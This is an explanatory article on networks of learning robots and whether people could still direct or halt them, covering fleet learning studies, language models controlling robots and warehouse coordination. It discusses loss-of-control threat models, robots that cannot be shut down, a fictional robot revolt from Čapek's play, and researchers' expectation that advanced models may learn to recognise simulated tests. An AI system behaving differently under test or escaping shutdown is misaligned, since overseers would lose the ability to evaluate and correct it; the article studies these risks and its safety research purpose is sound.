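# Networks of Learning Robots and the Problem of Controlling Them

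## What is the scenario, and who has taken it seriously?

A robot network is a group of robots in which what one does or learns changes what the others do, through messages, shared software or shared surroundings. Small networks already work in warehouses, where many robots carry goods across the same floor. AI safety researchers, and a playwright long before them, have asked whether anyone could still direct or stop such networks if they grew larger and more skilled while people watched them less closely. Part of the concern is about ordinary engineering problems, such as dropped radio links and the limit on how many robots one person can watch. The rest is a far more contested worry about catastrophe.

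### The basic terms

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In an arm that folds towels, the policy takes in camera images and joint angles and sends out motor commands many times a second. For decades each policy did one job. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that began work in 2026, gives as examples a policy that stitches wounds and another that climbs stairs.

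A vision-language-action model is a policy with a much wider range. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "unload the truck", and outputs movements. One popular way to build one is to start with an existing model of pictures and text, which produces text in small units called tokens. Engineers make its least-used tokens stand for movements, then train it further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, until it outputs the movements the person made when given the same images and instruction. The model keeps some of its earlier general knowledge, which is why it can cope with an instruction like "tidy the kitchen" at all.

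A fleet is the set of robots that one operator runs, usually on the same software. The robots need not work together. A company's robotaxis are a fleet even though each car drives its own passenger. The robots in a swarm pursue a common task in one place by following local rules, without a central planner. For example, twenty robot mowers could mow a park together if each headed for the longest grass it could detect and kept two metres from its neighbours. A central coordinator is a single program that assigns tasks or paths to many robots, as when one warehouse computer sends each machine to a shelf and keeps their routes apart. A drone light show looks like a swarm but usually isn't one, because someone computed every flight path beforehand. "Robot network" covers all of these arrangements whenever the robots affect one another. Two vacuum cleaners that share a map of a flat are a robot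 network, since a chair that one finds changes the other's route.

### Four steps

An invented example makes the scenario easier to follow. A company leases delivery robots to hospitals.

First, the robots become competent at physical tasks. They begin by carrying linen along marked corridors, and some years later they open doors, restock cupboards and help to lift patients. Real robots were only part of the way there by mid-2026. The Physical AI Safety Institute put typical published success rates for general-purpose robot models at 80 to 90 per cent in controlled tests, too low for anyone to want such a robot at home. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research organisation Convergent Robotics, say that models with large and varied training data still fail at manipulation tasks that are new to them, though they also say that recent models have achieved impressive results in unfamiliar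 kitchens and bedrooms. Investors are betting on rapid improvement. By the Institute's count, companies building robot models and humanoids have raised more than $18.7 billion.

Second, the robots pool their experience. When one robot works out how to get through a stiff fire door, the company uses the recording to improve the policy that all its robots run. Companies do this because data is scarce and working robots produce more of it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1 per cent of the computing power used to train leading AI models in other fields. A lack of data appears to be holding them back.

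Third, the robots coordinate and relay messages among themselves. They decide which of them takes the lift, and one in the basement, out of radio range, sends its report through another on the stairs. The Institute notes that robot makers already have strong reasons to put the computing on the robot itself, because a distant server adds delay and connections drop. Once robots make decisions on board, letting them exchange messages directly is a small additional change.

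Fourth, people come to rely on the robots and supervise them less. The hospital stops hiring night porters and builds a new wing with store rooms that only robots serve. Alt and colleagues argue that this kind of redesign has already happened in warehouses and ports, and that people who no longer do a job lose the practical understanding they would need to perform, maintain or control it. They compare the result to urban planners' struggle to undo decades of building for cars.

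Each of the four steps has a commercial reason, so the scenario doesn't require a robot that wants to escape. That makes it much more plausible than a story about a revolt. It is also less dramatic, because none of the steps amounts to a catastrophe, and whether they make one more likely is a separate question. Some steps could also happen without the others. For example, a hospital could become just as dependent on robots that never exchange messages and take all their orders from one central coordinator.

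### Three meanings of "hard to control"

People who call a system hard to control may mean quite different things. Take the same invented hospital on the night of a fire.

People may be unable to give the robots effective orders. For example, a duty manager might tell the robots to keep the east corridor clear. Every robot receives the order, but their rules for avoiding each other keep pushing some of them back into the corridor, so it stays full.

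People may be unable to halt the system. The stop command never reaches the robots in the basement, so somebody has to switch them off by hand, which is slow for a whole fleet. Alt and colleagues expect that a shutdown may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while the alternative, a permanent network connection to every robot, has its own security and privacy problems.

Or people may be able to halt the system but be unwilling to accept the consequences. In a hospital, for example, the stop button might work, but nobody presses it because without the robots no one is left to carry blood to the operating theatre.

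These problems are worth separating because their remedies have so little in common. A better radio link helps when a stop command fails to arrive, but it doesn't help a hospital without porters, where the remedy is to keep porters on the payroll.

Official definitions mostly concern the first two meanings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers orders and halting, but not the consequences of halting. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only when systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to the security association ASIS International, the 2026 edition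 adds that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, and that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of such an event, with some calling it implausible and others likely enough to worry about.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts events into deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. These categories concern how hard it is to contain damage, whereas the hospital's problem is how hard it is to do without machines that are working as intended. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) comes closer to that problem, describing a loss of control that builds up through drift, dependency and the displacement of people, and never arrives as a single event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, 2026) also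 comes closer, because it defines control as setting goals and achieving them. On that definition, people can lose control gradually, to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and a hospital that is afraid to switch off its robots has already lost some, even if every robot obeys.

### A play and a plan for Mars

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923. Its robots are artificial workers made of synthetic living matter, and a factory on a remote island sells them by the thousand. By the second act, ten years later, human births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". Asked whether anyone has demanded that the factory stop altogether, Dr. Gall,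 the head of its physiological department, replies that no one has the courage. People would stone anyone who did, he says, because it is more convenient to have robots do the work. The people in the play are unwilling to give up this convenience while they can still halt production, and they later lose the power to halt it.

The robots then form a network. Those in Le Havre found an organisation and issue a manifesto to all other robots, and soon the robots hold the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The factory's managers, cut off on their island, see the mail boat arrive exactly on time and conclude that people have won, but the boat carries only bales of the robots' leaflets. Before he learns this, the general manager announces a remedy he calls "National Robots", a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language so that they can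 never understand one another and combine. He has also been counting on the robots' inability to make more of themselves without a secret manuscript. He is right that they need it, but this does not save the humans. His wife has just burned the manuscript, and the robots kill every human being but one and then face extinction themselves.

Čapek's play is not evidence of how real machines would behave, and its revolt depends on deliberate hatred, which arises after Gall secretly makes a few hundred robots more human. But Čapek saw that human dependence on robots, communication between robots and robots' ability to reproduce are separate matters, and later writers have had to make the same distinction again.

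In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989), two roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that planetary rovers would be more reliable without control from Earth. Remote control at planetary distances means waiting minutes or hours to correct an error, whereas a robot that senses the force on its own leg can react at once. A rover without ground control also needs much less communications equipment, so it has less to go wrong. Brooks and Flynn proposed sending many small rovers of one or two kilograms, any of which could fail without ending the mission. A single large rover, they argued, is so expensive to lose that its planners will keep it away from the most interesting ground.

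Brooks and Flynn could point to a working robot, Genghis, a six-legged walker that weighed less than a kilogram and took twelve weeks from conception to completion. Its control system consisted of 57 small logic circuits with timers. Only five had a central role; otherwise each leg had its own rules, such as one that lowered it whenever it was raised. They suggested that a hundred robots of this size might heap up lunar soil for a future colony, months or years before the first crew arrived, without communicating with Earth. Further ahead, they envisaged "gnat robots", complete robots on silicon chips, millions of which could cover a planet. In the journal version of the paper, they advise readers not to think of a swarm of gnats "as machines which are told what to do".

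The argument is a good one for Mars, where nobody lives and a stray one-kilogram rover can hurt no one. The planned successor to Genghis would have walked for about 30 minutes and then recharged in the sun for some four and a half hours. These robots ran fixed programs and did not pool their experience. Brooks and Flynn deliberately gave up the power to issue orders, and the question of halting the robots hardly arose. Their reasoning about delay and dependence on a distant controller has lasted, and it also applies to a delivery robot in a hospital, where there are people it could hurt.

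### Who works on it now

The Physical AI Safety Institute, which Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking launched in mid-2026 with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, wants to build a research community through fellowships, workshops and an online course. It focuses on robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. It leaves aside everyday failures that would keep a robot off the market, reasoning that manufacturers must fix those anyway. Only one of the eight risks it lists depends on large numbers of robots, and that risk concerns the power they would give their owner. The list does not cover the robots' effects on each other. *CoRL 2026* (Häon, 2026), the call for papers for the Institute's first workshop, also omits these effects from its topics, which include the inner workings of vision-language-action models, attacks that trick robots into harmful acts, and monitoring during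 operation.

Convergent Robotics plans to attack robot models to find their weaknesses. It plans to do this on physical robots because its founders expect advanced models to learn to recognise a simulated test. The founders also helped organise a workshop on safe physical AI at IJCAI (2026), an AI conference in Bremen. Their work also covers fleets and self-replication. In a talk, *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, Alt described five threat scenarios, including one in which self-replicating machines capture infrastructure, and said that a lack of empirical evidence is holding back progress on all five. Alt and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have yet to agree even on its questions.

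Coefficient Giving comes closest to addressing robot networks. In a research note on robotics, part of a series on neglected areas, it asks what a "robot army" would technically require and lists swarm coordination and self-repair as possible requirements. It also asks how monitoring and shutdown work once AI has a body. It offers funding to people who will research these questions but does not answer them itself. In academic work, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) treats the risks of robots as a policy matter, and *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered safeguards because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

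Claims that this problem is neglected call for some caution. The Physical AI Safety Institute writes that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero", but it is itself raising funds and recruiting researchers. Convergent Robotics endorses the Institute's case, so the two are not really independent sources. Research on safe robotics also goes back decades. The Institute acknowledges this work but describes it as almost entirely about narrow tasks, such as keeping a factory arm from hitting a worker.

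Writers on the safety of physical AI call multi-robot systems the most speculative part of their subject and the part least supported by existing work. Most of the research they can draw on studies one robot at a time. Coefficient Giving finds good and growing technical work on what robots can do, but almost no one studying what those results mean for catastrophic risk.

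## How do robots improve by sharing what they learn?

A policy is a computer file, so engineers can copy it. If one robot's experience improves the policy, every robot that loads the new version gets the improvement at once, including robots that have never attempted the task. People can't copy skills this way. Someone who has learned to fold a shirt has to teach the next person, who starts with almost as little skill as the first did.

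Companies organise this as a loop. Many robots attempt a task using the same policy, and each uploads a recording of its camera images, joint positions and motor commands. A program on a central server, called the learner, uses the recordings to adjust the policy. All the robots then receive the new version, including any flaws in it, and their next attempts produce the next recordings.

In 2016, Gu, Holly, Lillicrap and Levine at Google built an early version of this loop. Several robot arms practised at once while a separate program trained one policy from their pooled attempts. Yahya and colleagues used a similar setup to train a shared policy for arms that worked from camera images.

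### Failures as search queries

Learning is the hardest step in the loop, because a recording of a failed attempt shows what the robot did but not what it should have done. Usually, an expert supplies the missing action by watching the robots and taking over by remote control when one gets into trouble. But an expert can watch only so many robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, a method that needs no more help from experts once the robots are reasonably competent.

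Getting the robots to that point takes a lot of human work. For each task the team started with π0, an existing vision-language-action model, and trained it on human demonstrations. The resulting policies succeeded in an average of 36.3 per cent of trials. Expert corrections, collected from many robots in parallel, raised the average to 81.0 per cent before Collective Experience Learning began.

From here on the robots choose all their own movements. After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure and puts the objects back for the next one. Successful attempts go into a shared store, which discards its oldest recordings as new ones arrive. The learner uses a failed attempt to search the store for successes that might help, but never imitates the failure itself.

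In an invented example, a robot packing a phone box jams the charger against the edge. The learner takes up to three seconds of the recording, stopping a third of a second before the end because the last frames may show only the aftermath. It then searches the store for stretches where a successful robot saw a similar scene with its arms in a similar position. A stretch can match even if the successful robot moved only half as fast. The learner keeps the ten closest stretches, regardless of which robots they came from, and adds a second of recording at each end to include how the robot got into that position and what it did next. Some of the ten may show a robot straightening a charger that was about to jam.

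Those stretches then get more weight in training. The learner treats the recordings as short runs of movement, and each run has a weight, w. After every search the weight changes as follows:

new w = 0.88 × old w + f

Here f is the fraction of the run that lies inside a stretch the search has just found. The learner picks a run for training with probability equal to the run's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A run that lies wholly inside a matching stretch gains 1 in weight. If no later search finds it, about 0.28 of that gain is left after ten more searches. The policy therefore trains often on problems that keep coming up, and less and less on problems the robots have overcome. It trains by imitation, learning to reproduce the selected movements.

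This design can spread only what at least one robot has already managed to do. If no robot has ever got the plug into the socket, the store contains nothing useful for that task. This is partly why the demonstrations and corrections at the start matter.

The team tested the method on two-armed AgiBot G2 robots, using a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks. They ran 120 trials of each policy, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The table shows success rates before and after Collective Experience Learning, for the largest fleet the team used on each task.

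| Task | Robots in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two flowers and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger, unplug the phone, set the phone down | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Place and tighten two screws on a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and its accessories in a box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The flower result is one fewer failure in 120 trials, which is too small a difference to show improvement. The other four results are substantial. To pack the phone box, the robot has to place five objects and close the lid, which takes two to three minutes. Failures on this task fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. The trained policies also beat people who operated the same robots by remote control, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. That is less impressive than it may sound, because the people had to use a robot's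 arms instead of their own hands.

These rates are well above the 80 to 90 per cent that the Physical AI Safety Institute gave as typical a few months earlier. But the Institute was describing general-purpose models, whereas each of these policies does one task, at a workstation set up for it, on one model of robot. The policy had not been used on the two test robots before, but they were the same model as the robots it already ran on.

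### When more robots helped

The team also trained with fleets of different sizes, keeping each robot's working time the same. Success rates generally rose with fleet size on all five tasks. On phone packing, the policy trained with 16 robots succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, and the one trained with 96 robots succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time.

Learning with a small fleet sometimes made policies worse, as it did for the stool and the phone box with eight robots. The team suggested that eight robots don't collect enough varied successes to match the many ways the policy can fail.

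On the three harder tasks, however, training with expert corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse than training on demonstrations alone, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to one robot and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but the gains then levelled off on phone charging and phone packing, and success fell on the stool task. The team suspects that the people making corrections could not keep up with so many robots, though it also notes that the data had changed. If people were the bottleneck, companies have a strong reason to stop relying on them for corrections.

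The fleet-size experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from having more robots or from more total hours of work. Since each robot worked for the same time, 96 robots made roughly six times as many attempts as 16 did. Perhaps 16 robots working six times as long would have done just as well, in which case a small operator could catch up with a large one by running its robots for longer. But if the improvement came from variety among the robots, longer running times wouldn't make up for having a smaller fleet. The poor results from correcting a single robot are weak evidence that variety was the cause.

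More recordings alone are not enough. With 16 robots on phone packing, the team switched off the search and let the learner pick successful movements at random. The success rate fell from 79.2 per cent to 64.2 per cent, so the robots got worse by copying their own successes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves that copying successes improves a policy and that a well-aimed search improves it further, but the proof covers only a single, sufficiently small update that uses fresh attempts. Real training makes many updates with older attempts.

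Other choices mattered too. The extra second at each end of a matching stretch mattered even more than the search, and without it success was 57.5 per cent. Success was 75.0 per cent when a new version of the policy went into use after every 100 training steps instead of the standard 500. So a company that connects its robots and starts collecting data may not improve them, and could easily make its whole fleet worse.

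Unreliable hardware was a smaller obstacle. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 on one day and produced 9,834 attempts. Something broke every 22 minutes on average, and 22 of the robots had at least one fault. Yet the robots lost only 1.3 per cent of their working time to faults, because the software restarted each failed robot's program separately while the others carried on. The team also estimated that the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts if every policy update had waited for all the robots to finish an attempt. The policy ran on cloud servers that day and sent movements to the robots, so an update reached the whole fleet without anyone installing anything on a robot.

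### Learning from the failures themselves

*Learning while Deploying*, published in April 2026 by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, is less selective. The learner uses everything the fleet records, including failed and half-finished attempts, recoveries and the moments when a person took over. It trains one policy for eight tasks, including brewing Gongfu tea, mixing a cocktail and restocking groceries. Several of the tasks take three to five minutes.

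Robots can't learn from a failure by imitating it, so AgiBot uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from how well its actions turn out. Alongside the policy, the learner trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt will end if the robot makes a given movement in a given situation. Training then shifts the policy towards movements with higher estimates. These estimates are hard to learn because the result is known only at the end of an attempt. If a robot spills the tea because it gripped the pot badly two minutes earlier, the critic has to learn that the grip led to the spill. AgiBot's method passes the final result backwards through the recording several steps at a time. The critic also estimates a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number, which makes it less likely to overrate movements that the robots have rarely tried.

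This looks like the better design for mistakes that surface late. Collective Experience Learning searches for similar successes using only the last few seconds of a failed attempt. If a bad grip in the first minute causes a spill in the third, the search may find successes that resemble the spill and miss the grip. The phone box was a fair test of this weakness because it is a long task in which early errors can affect later steps. Two failures in 120 suggest that the weakness was not serious there.

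AgiBot reports higher success rates than earlier training methods, especially on the long tasks, which the robots also finished faster. It presents these results in a chart and gives no figures in its text. The two projects also used different tasks and robots, so their results can't fairly rank the methods. *Learning from Fleet Experience* compares its method with two other kinds of reinforcement learning and reports leads of 12.3 and 11.5 percentage points. However, one of those methods learned from a single robot, and the other got only one round of improvement.

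### What people still supply

A fleet that a company describes as self-improving may still depend on people. During the 96-robot run, the robots stopped for an hour at noon because their operators went to lunch. People had given the original demonstrations and corrections. On the day, people also marked every attempt, watched for danger, repaired hardware and put the objects back, for example by unpacking a phone box after a robot had packed it.

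Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so somebody had to judge one every two and a half seconds. The method saves the expensive work of skilled operators at remote controls, but the work of marking and resetting still grows in proportion to the fleet. The robots supplied their own movements to imitate, which is a real change, but the term "self-improving" implies much more.

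But I don't expect all of this human work to last. Marking looks the easiest to automate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites a 2025 project by Ghasemipour and colleagues in which a fleet practised with automatic success detectors and little supervision. Resetting is harder because somebody or something has to move the objects back, but a robot that can pack a box may well learn to unpack it for the next attempt.

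Marking is also how people tell the fleet what counts as success. A person can notice that the robot closed the lid but cracked the phone, and mark the attempt as a failure. An automatic detector that checks only the lid would add that attempt to the store as an example for every robot to follow. A fleet that needs no one to mark its attempts can also keep working without breaks.

Recording demonstrations for robots has become an industry. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, describes a Chinese company, Maniformer, that pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they record with its hand-held grippers. The company started in February and has collected more than a million hours of data. Software may also take over some of this work. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), general-purpose AI agents carried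 out simulated handling tasks without any human demonstrations. Their successful attempts can serve as training data for other robot policies.

### A general model at the controls

Those agents belong to a second route to skilled robots, which needs no fleet. In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT computer scientist Isola (2026) points out that a large language model that can use a web browser as a tool could use a robot in the same way. The robot sends its camera images to the model over the internet, and the model sends back motor commands. Isola compares the model to a puppeteer. The robot's software only has to give the model access to the sensors and motors, so the robot doesn't have to be built for this purpose.

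For years many researchers thought general AI models were too slow to control robots and too poor at judging space. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found in July 2026 that these models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by supervising an existing controller. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes it directing a gripper to exact positions, which earlier general models had left to a specialised model. People soon had it slicing cucumbers, and with a cheap arm and some brushes it produced a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five rounds. But it paused for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is far too slow for most jobs.

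Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test from November. Nine language models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and then ten scored attempts in rooms with different layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

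The results varied widely by task. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages in its way, and Astra was perfect on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. But across all the models, only five dishes in 90 attempts ended up in the dishwasher, and no laundry made it into the washing machine. Most of the difficulty was in using the hands. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every model that got a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms, without using the fingers. A separate controller kept the robot upright throughout, so even in these tests the language model was not doing everything.

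After practicing, each model kept a set of files containing notes and code it had written for itself. All ten scored attempts started from a copy of those files. Robots can also share experience this way, which takes far fewer resources than retraining a policy. An operator could give the same notes to a thousand robots, and a person could at least read them first, which nobody can usefully do with the numbers inside a policy.

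### Why this could make the change less gradual

Fleet learning is slow enough for people to follow. For each new task, Collective Experience Learning required demonstrations, corrections, a row of identical workstations and people to mark the robots' attempts. Isola says robot software in general is similar, because engineers fit a model to each type of robot, which makes adding new abilities slow and deliberate.

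Once a robot's software gives access to language models in the cloud, the robot's abilities depend on which model its owner connects, and they can change on the day a company releases a better one. The same release reaches factory arms, delivery robots and perhaps cars. Isola claims that moderate ability could spread very quickly through machines that people already own, though specialised systems still perform far better. A regulator who counts new robots would miss this change. Isola also warns that an intruder might use the same connection that lets a model steer a robot.

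Robots can improve even without a new model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve, which had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes and costing $164.34 per attempt in AI processing. Robocurve then let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, taking a median of four minutes and costing $12.72 per attempt, which is still very expensive for such a simple task.

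Wang Xingxing, the head of Unitree, said in August that a general breakthrough in robot ability could take a decade. After Astra came out, he shortened that to one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. Wang sells robots, so he has a reason to be optimistic in public, but he had the same reason in August. The change in his forecast is therefore more informative than the forecast itself.

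The objections to this approach are practical. Models this large can't run on board a robot, so a robot that depends on one can't function when its connection drops. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes around it. A likely compromise is to run a small policy on the robot for quick reactions and a large model elsewhere to decide what to do. Such small policies are becoming easier to move between machines. Google DeepMind (2026) says its latest on-device model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

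### How skilled robots were by late 2026

Progress sped up sharply in the autumn. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, on which the best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. Language models now hold the first two places. The ninefold figure refers to a policy's odds of beating π0, the model from which Collective Experience Learning started, so it can reflect a small change in how often the policy wins. A policy that goes from winning ten comparisons for each loss to winning ninety raises its share of wins only from 91 to 99 per cent. An easier figure to interpret is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time, which rose from 25 to 43 per cent in those three months on five long-running sets of tests. Playground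 sells evaluations, but it also reports that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Rankings of this kind depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which Astra briefly came first. Astra did very well on tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but badly on tasks that needed precise movement, such as putting tubes into a rack. If RoboDojo had included a few more tasks that needed precise movement, a specialised model might have come first.

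Long jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a test released on 28 November, gave nine models 16 complete jobs in settings such as cafés and laboratories. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of the models finished any of the jobs with a simulated robot body. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, which avoid the limits of a real body, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. The same model completed 46 of 80 shorter tasks that began from a prepared position. Much of the gap arises because a long job fails if any of its steps fails. If a job had five steps and each succeeded 46 times in 80, independently of the others, the whole job would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

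Robots have done better in factories. In November, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. Apptronik's humanoid robots used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took loose parts out of bulk containers and laid them in trays in the order each car on the line required. *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (Infobae, 2026) gives their success rate as 96 per cent.

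That still leaves one failure in 25, in a job that repeats all day. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. A car factory can choose accuracy, but a hospital that wants the same robot to open doors, restock cupboards and help lift patients would for now have to accept more mistakes.

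## How do many robots coordinate their movements and tasks?

Even skilled robots can get in each other's way. Someone or something has to decide which robot goes first and which robot does each job, and the method used affects how much people can see and change afterwards.

### Two robots in one aisle

In a hypothetical example, a storage aisle is six cells long and wide enough for only one robot. Robot A enters at cell 1 with a parcel for the far end, and robot B enters at cell 6 going the other way. Each robot moves forward if the next cell is free and otherwise waits. After two moves each, A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4. Each now blocks the other, so both wait forever. Engineers call this a deadlock, and neither robot has a fault to report because both are working correctly.

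Telling the robots to back out after ten seconds doesn't help, because both reverse at the same moment, find the aisle clear and drive back in.

A central coordinator can prevent the deadlock before either robot sets off. One common method uses a reservation table, which lists the cell each robot will occupy at each moment. In the version that *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes, the software books one robot's entire path before planning the next robot's. Here it books the aisle for A, finds no way through for B, and has B wait clear of the exit until A comes out. The table also lists moves between cells, because otherwise a plan could have two neighbouring robots swap places and collide.

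A priority rule can also break the deadlock, and it needs no coordinator. Suppose the robot with the lower serial number, A, keeps going and B backs out. If a third robot, C, has followed B into the aisle, B can't reverse until C does, so B has to temporarily take on A's priority and make C back out. Warehouse planners use a version of this called priority inheritance.

With the coordinator, one program decides which robot gives way. Its table shows where each robot was due to be, and a manager who wants robot B's parcel first can change one setting. If the robots instead settle this between themselves by message, a record exists only if they save their messages, and the manager has to change the rule for giving way on every robot. If the robots only watch each other, B might hold back when it sees robot A coming, but there are no messages to save, and the manager can only retrain the robots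 or block the end of the aisle.

One-lane corridors are common in real warehouses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Late Autumn*, simulated 100 robots on a floor modelled on an existing automated warehouse, where 470 of the 691 free cells lay in one-lane corridors. They had AI coding agents try to improve the central planner in six separate attempts. Three of the attempts produced the same rule, which gives a robot leaving a corridor priority over one entering it. The rule added 0.09 to 0.14 completed tasks per time step to a baseline of 1.23, a gain of roughly 7 to 11 per cent.

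### Amazon's coordinators and DeepFleet

Amazon announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still put the number at more than a million in October 2026. Amazon spreads the robots over more than 300 facilities, and each floor has its own central coordinator, so no single program directs them all. The coordinator assigns tasks, such as carrying a shelf of goods to a workstation.

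Getting all the robots to their destinations is harder than choosing the destinations, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of robots and the length of their routes. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* explains that the company's software previously planned each robot's path without considering the others, because planning all the paths together would have taken too long. However, Khan, Benosman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-robot Path Planning and Scheduling via Model Predictive Optimal Transport (MPC-OT)* that assigning robots their targets before planning their paths can produce overlapping paths and deadlocks.

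Joint planning has become much faster. *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* reports a method that plans for more than a thousand robots in under a minute and comes within 10 per cent of the best possible result. But a typical trip on an Amazon warehouse floor lasts about 60 seconds, so a plan that took most of a minute to compute would be ready only after many of the trips were over.

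A less demanding approach is to predict where jams will form and route robots around them. Amazon trained a set of four models for this purpose, called DeepFleet, on the movements of hundreds of thousands of its robots. Each model predicts a floor's next state from its recent state, then uses that prediction to make the next one. *DEEPFLEET* (2025) compared the models' forecasts of traffic 60 seconds ahead with seven days of real movements on seven floors that Amazon had kept out of the training data.

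| Model | What it takes in | Size (parameters) | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's immediate surroundings | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a web of connected locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot together with the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
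| Image-floor | The whole floor as a picture | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |

The congestion error is how far a model's forecast is from the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way, as a percentage of that share. If robots lost 20 per cent of their time and a model forecast 20.7 per cent, its error would be 3.5 per cent.

The robot-centric model did best overall, though the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. For each robot, the robot-centric model takes in the 30 nearest robots and the 100 nearest cells and objects, and predicts the robot's next action. A fixed routine then carries out the action, or makes the robot wait if another has already reserved the cells it needs. *DEEPFLEET* suggests that this works because robots mostly affect their neighbours, and the effects then spread across the floor, so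 a model that takes in the entire floor for every robot wastes much of its capacity. The image-floor model represented each robot as a single pixel, and its forecasts had robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. These results don't isolate the effect of model design, because the models also differed greatly in size and the robot-centric model had about seven times as much training data as the robot-floor model.

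A coordinator issues every task on these floors, but jams arise unplanned from many small encounters between robots. Amazon knows which algorithms its robots run, but Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power. So a manager with complete records and the authority to change any task may still be unable to predict how a change will affect traffic.

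The figure Amazon publicises most is separate from these results. When it announced DeepFleet, Amazon said the model would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet could already make robot deployments 10 per cent more efficient, though in the same article it described predicting congestion as the initial use and assigning tasks as a longer-term goal. Amazon doesn't explain in either account how it arrived at the number, and *DEEPFLEET* contains no test of travel time. The figure is plausible, since an earlier and simpler congestion model raised throughput by 4.4 per cent in simulations of a sorting centre, but it remains a company's estimate. An accurate traffic forecast also saves time only if the planner can make good use of it.

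### KinetIQ's four layers

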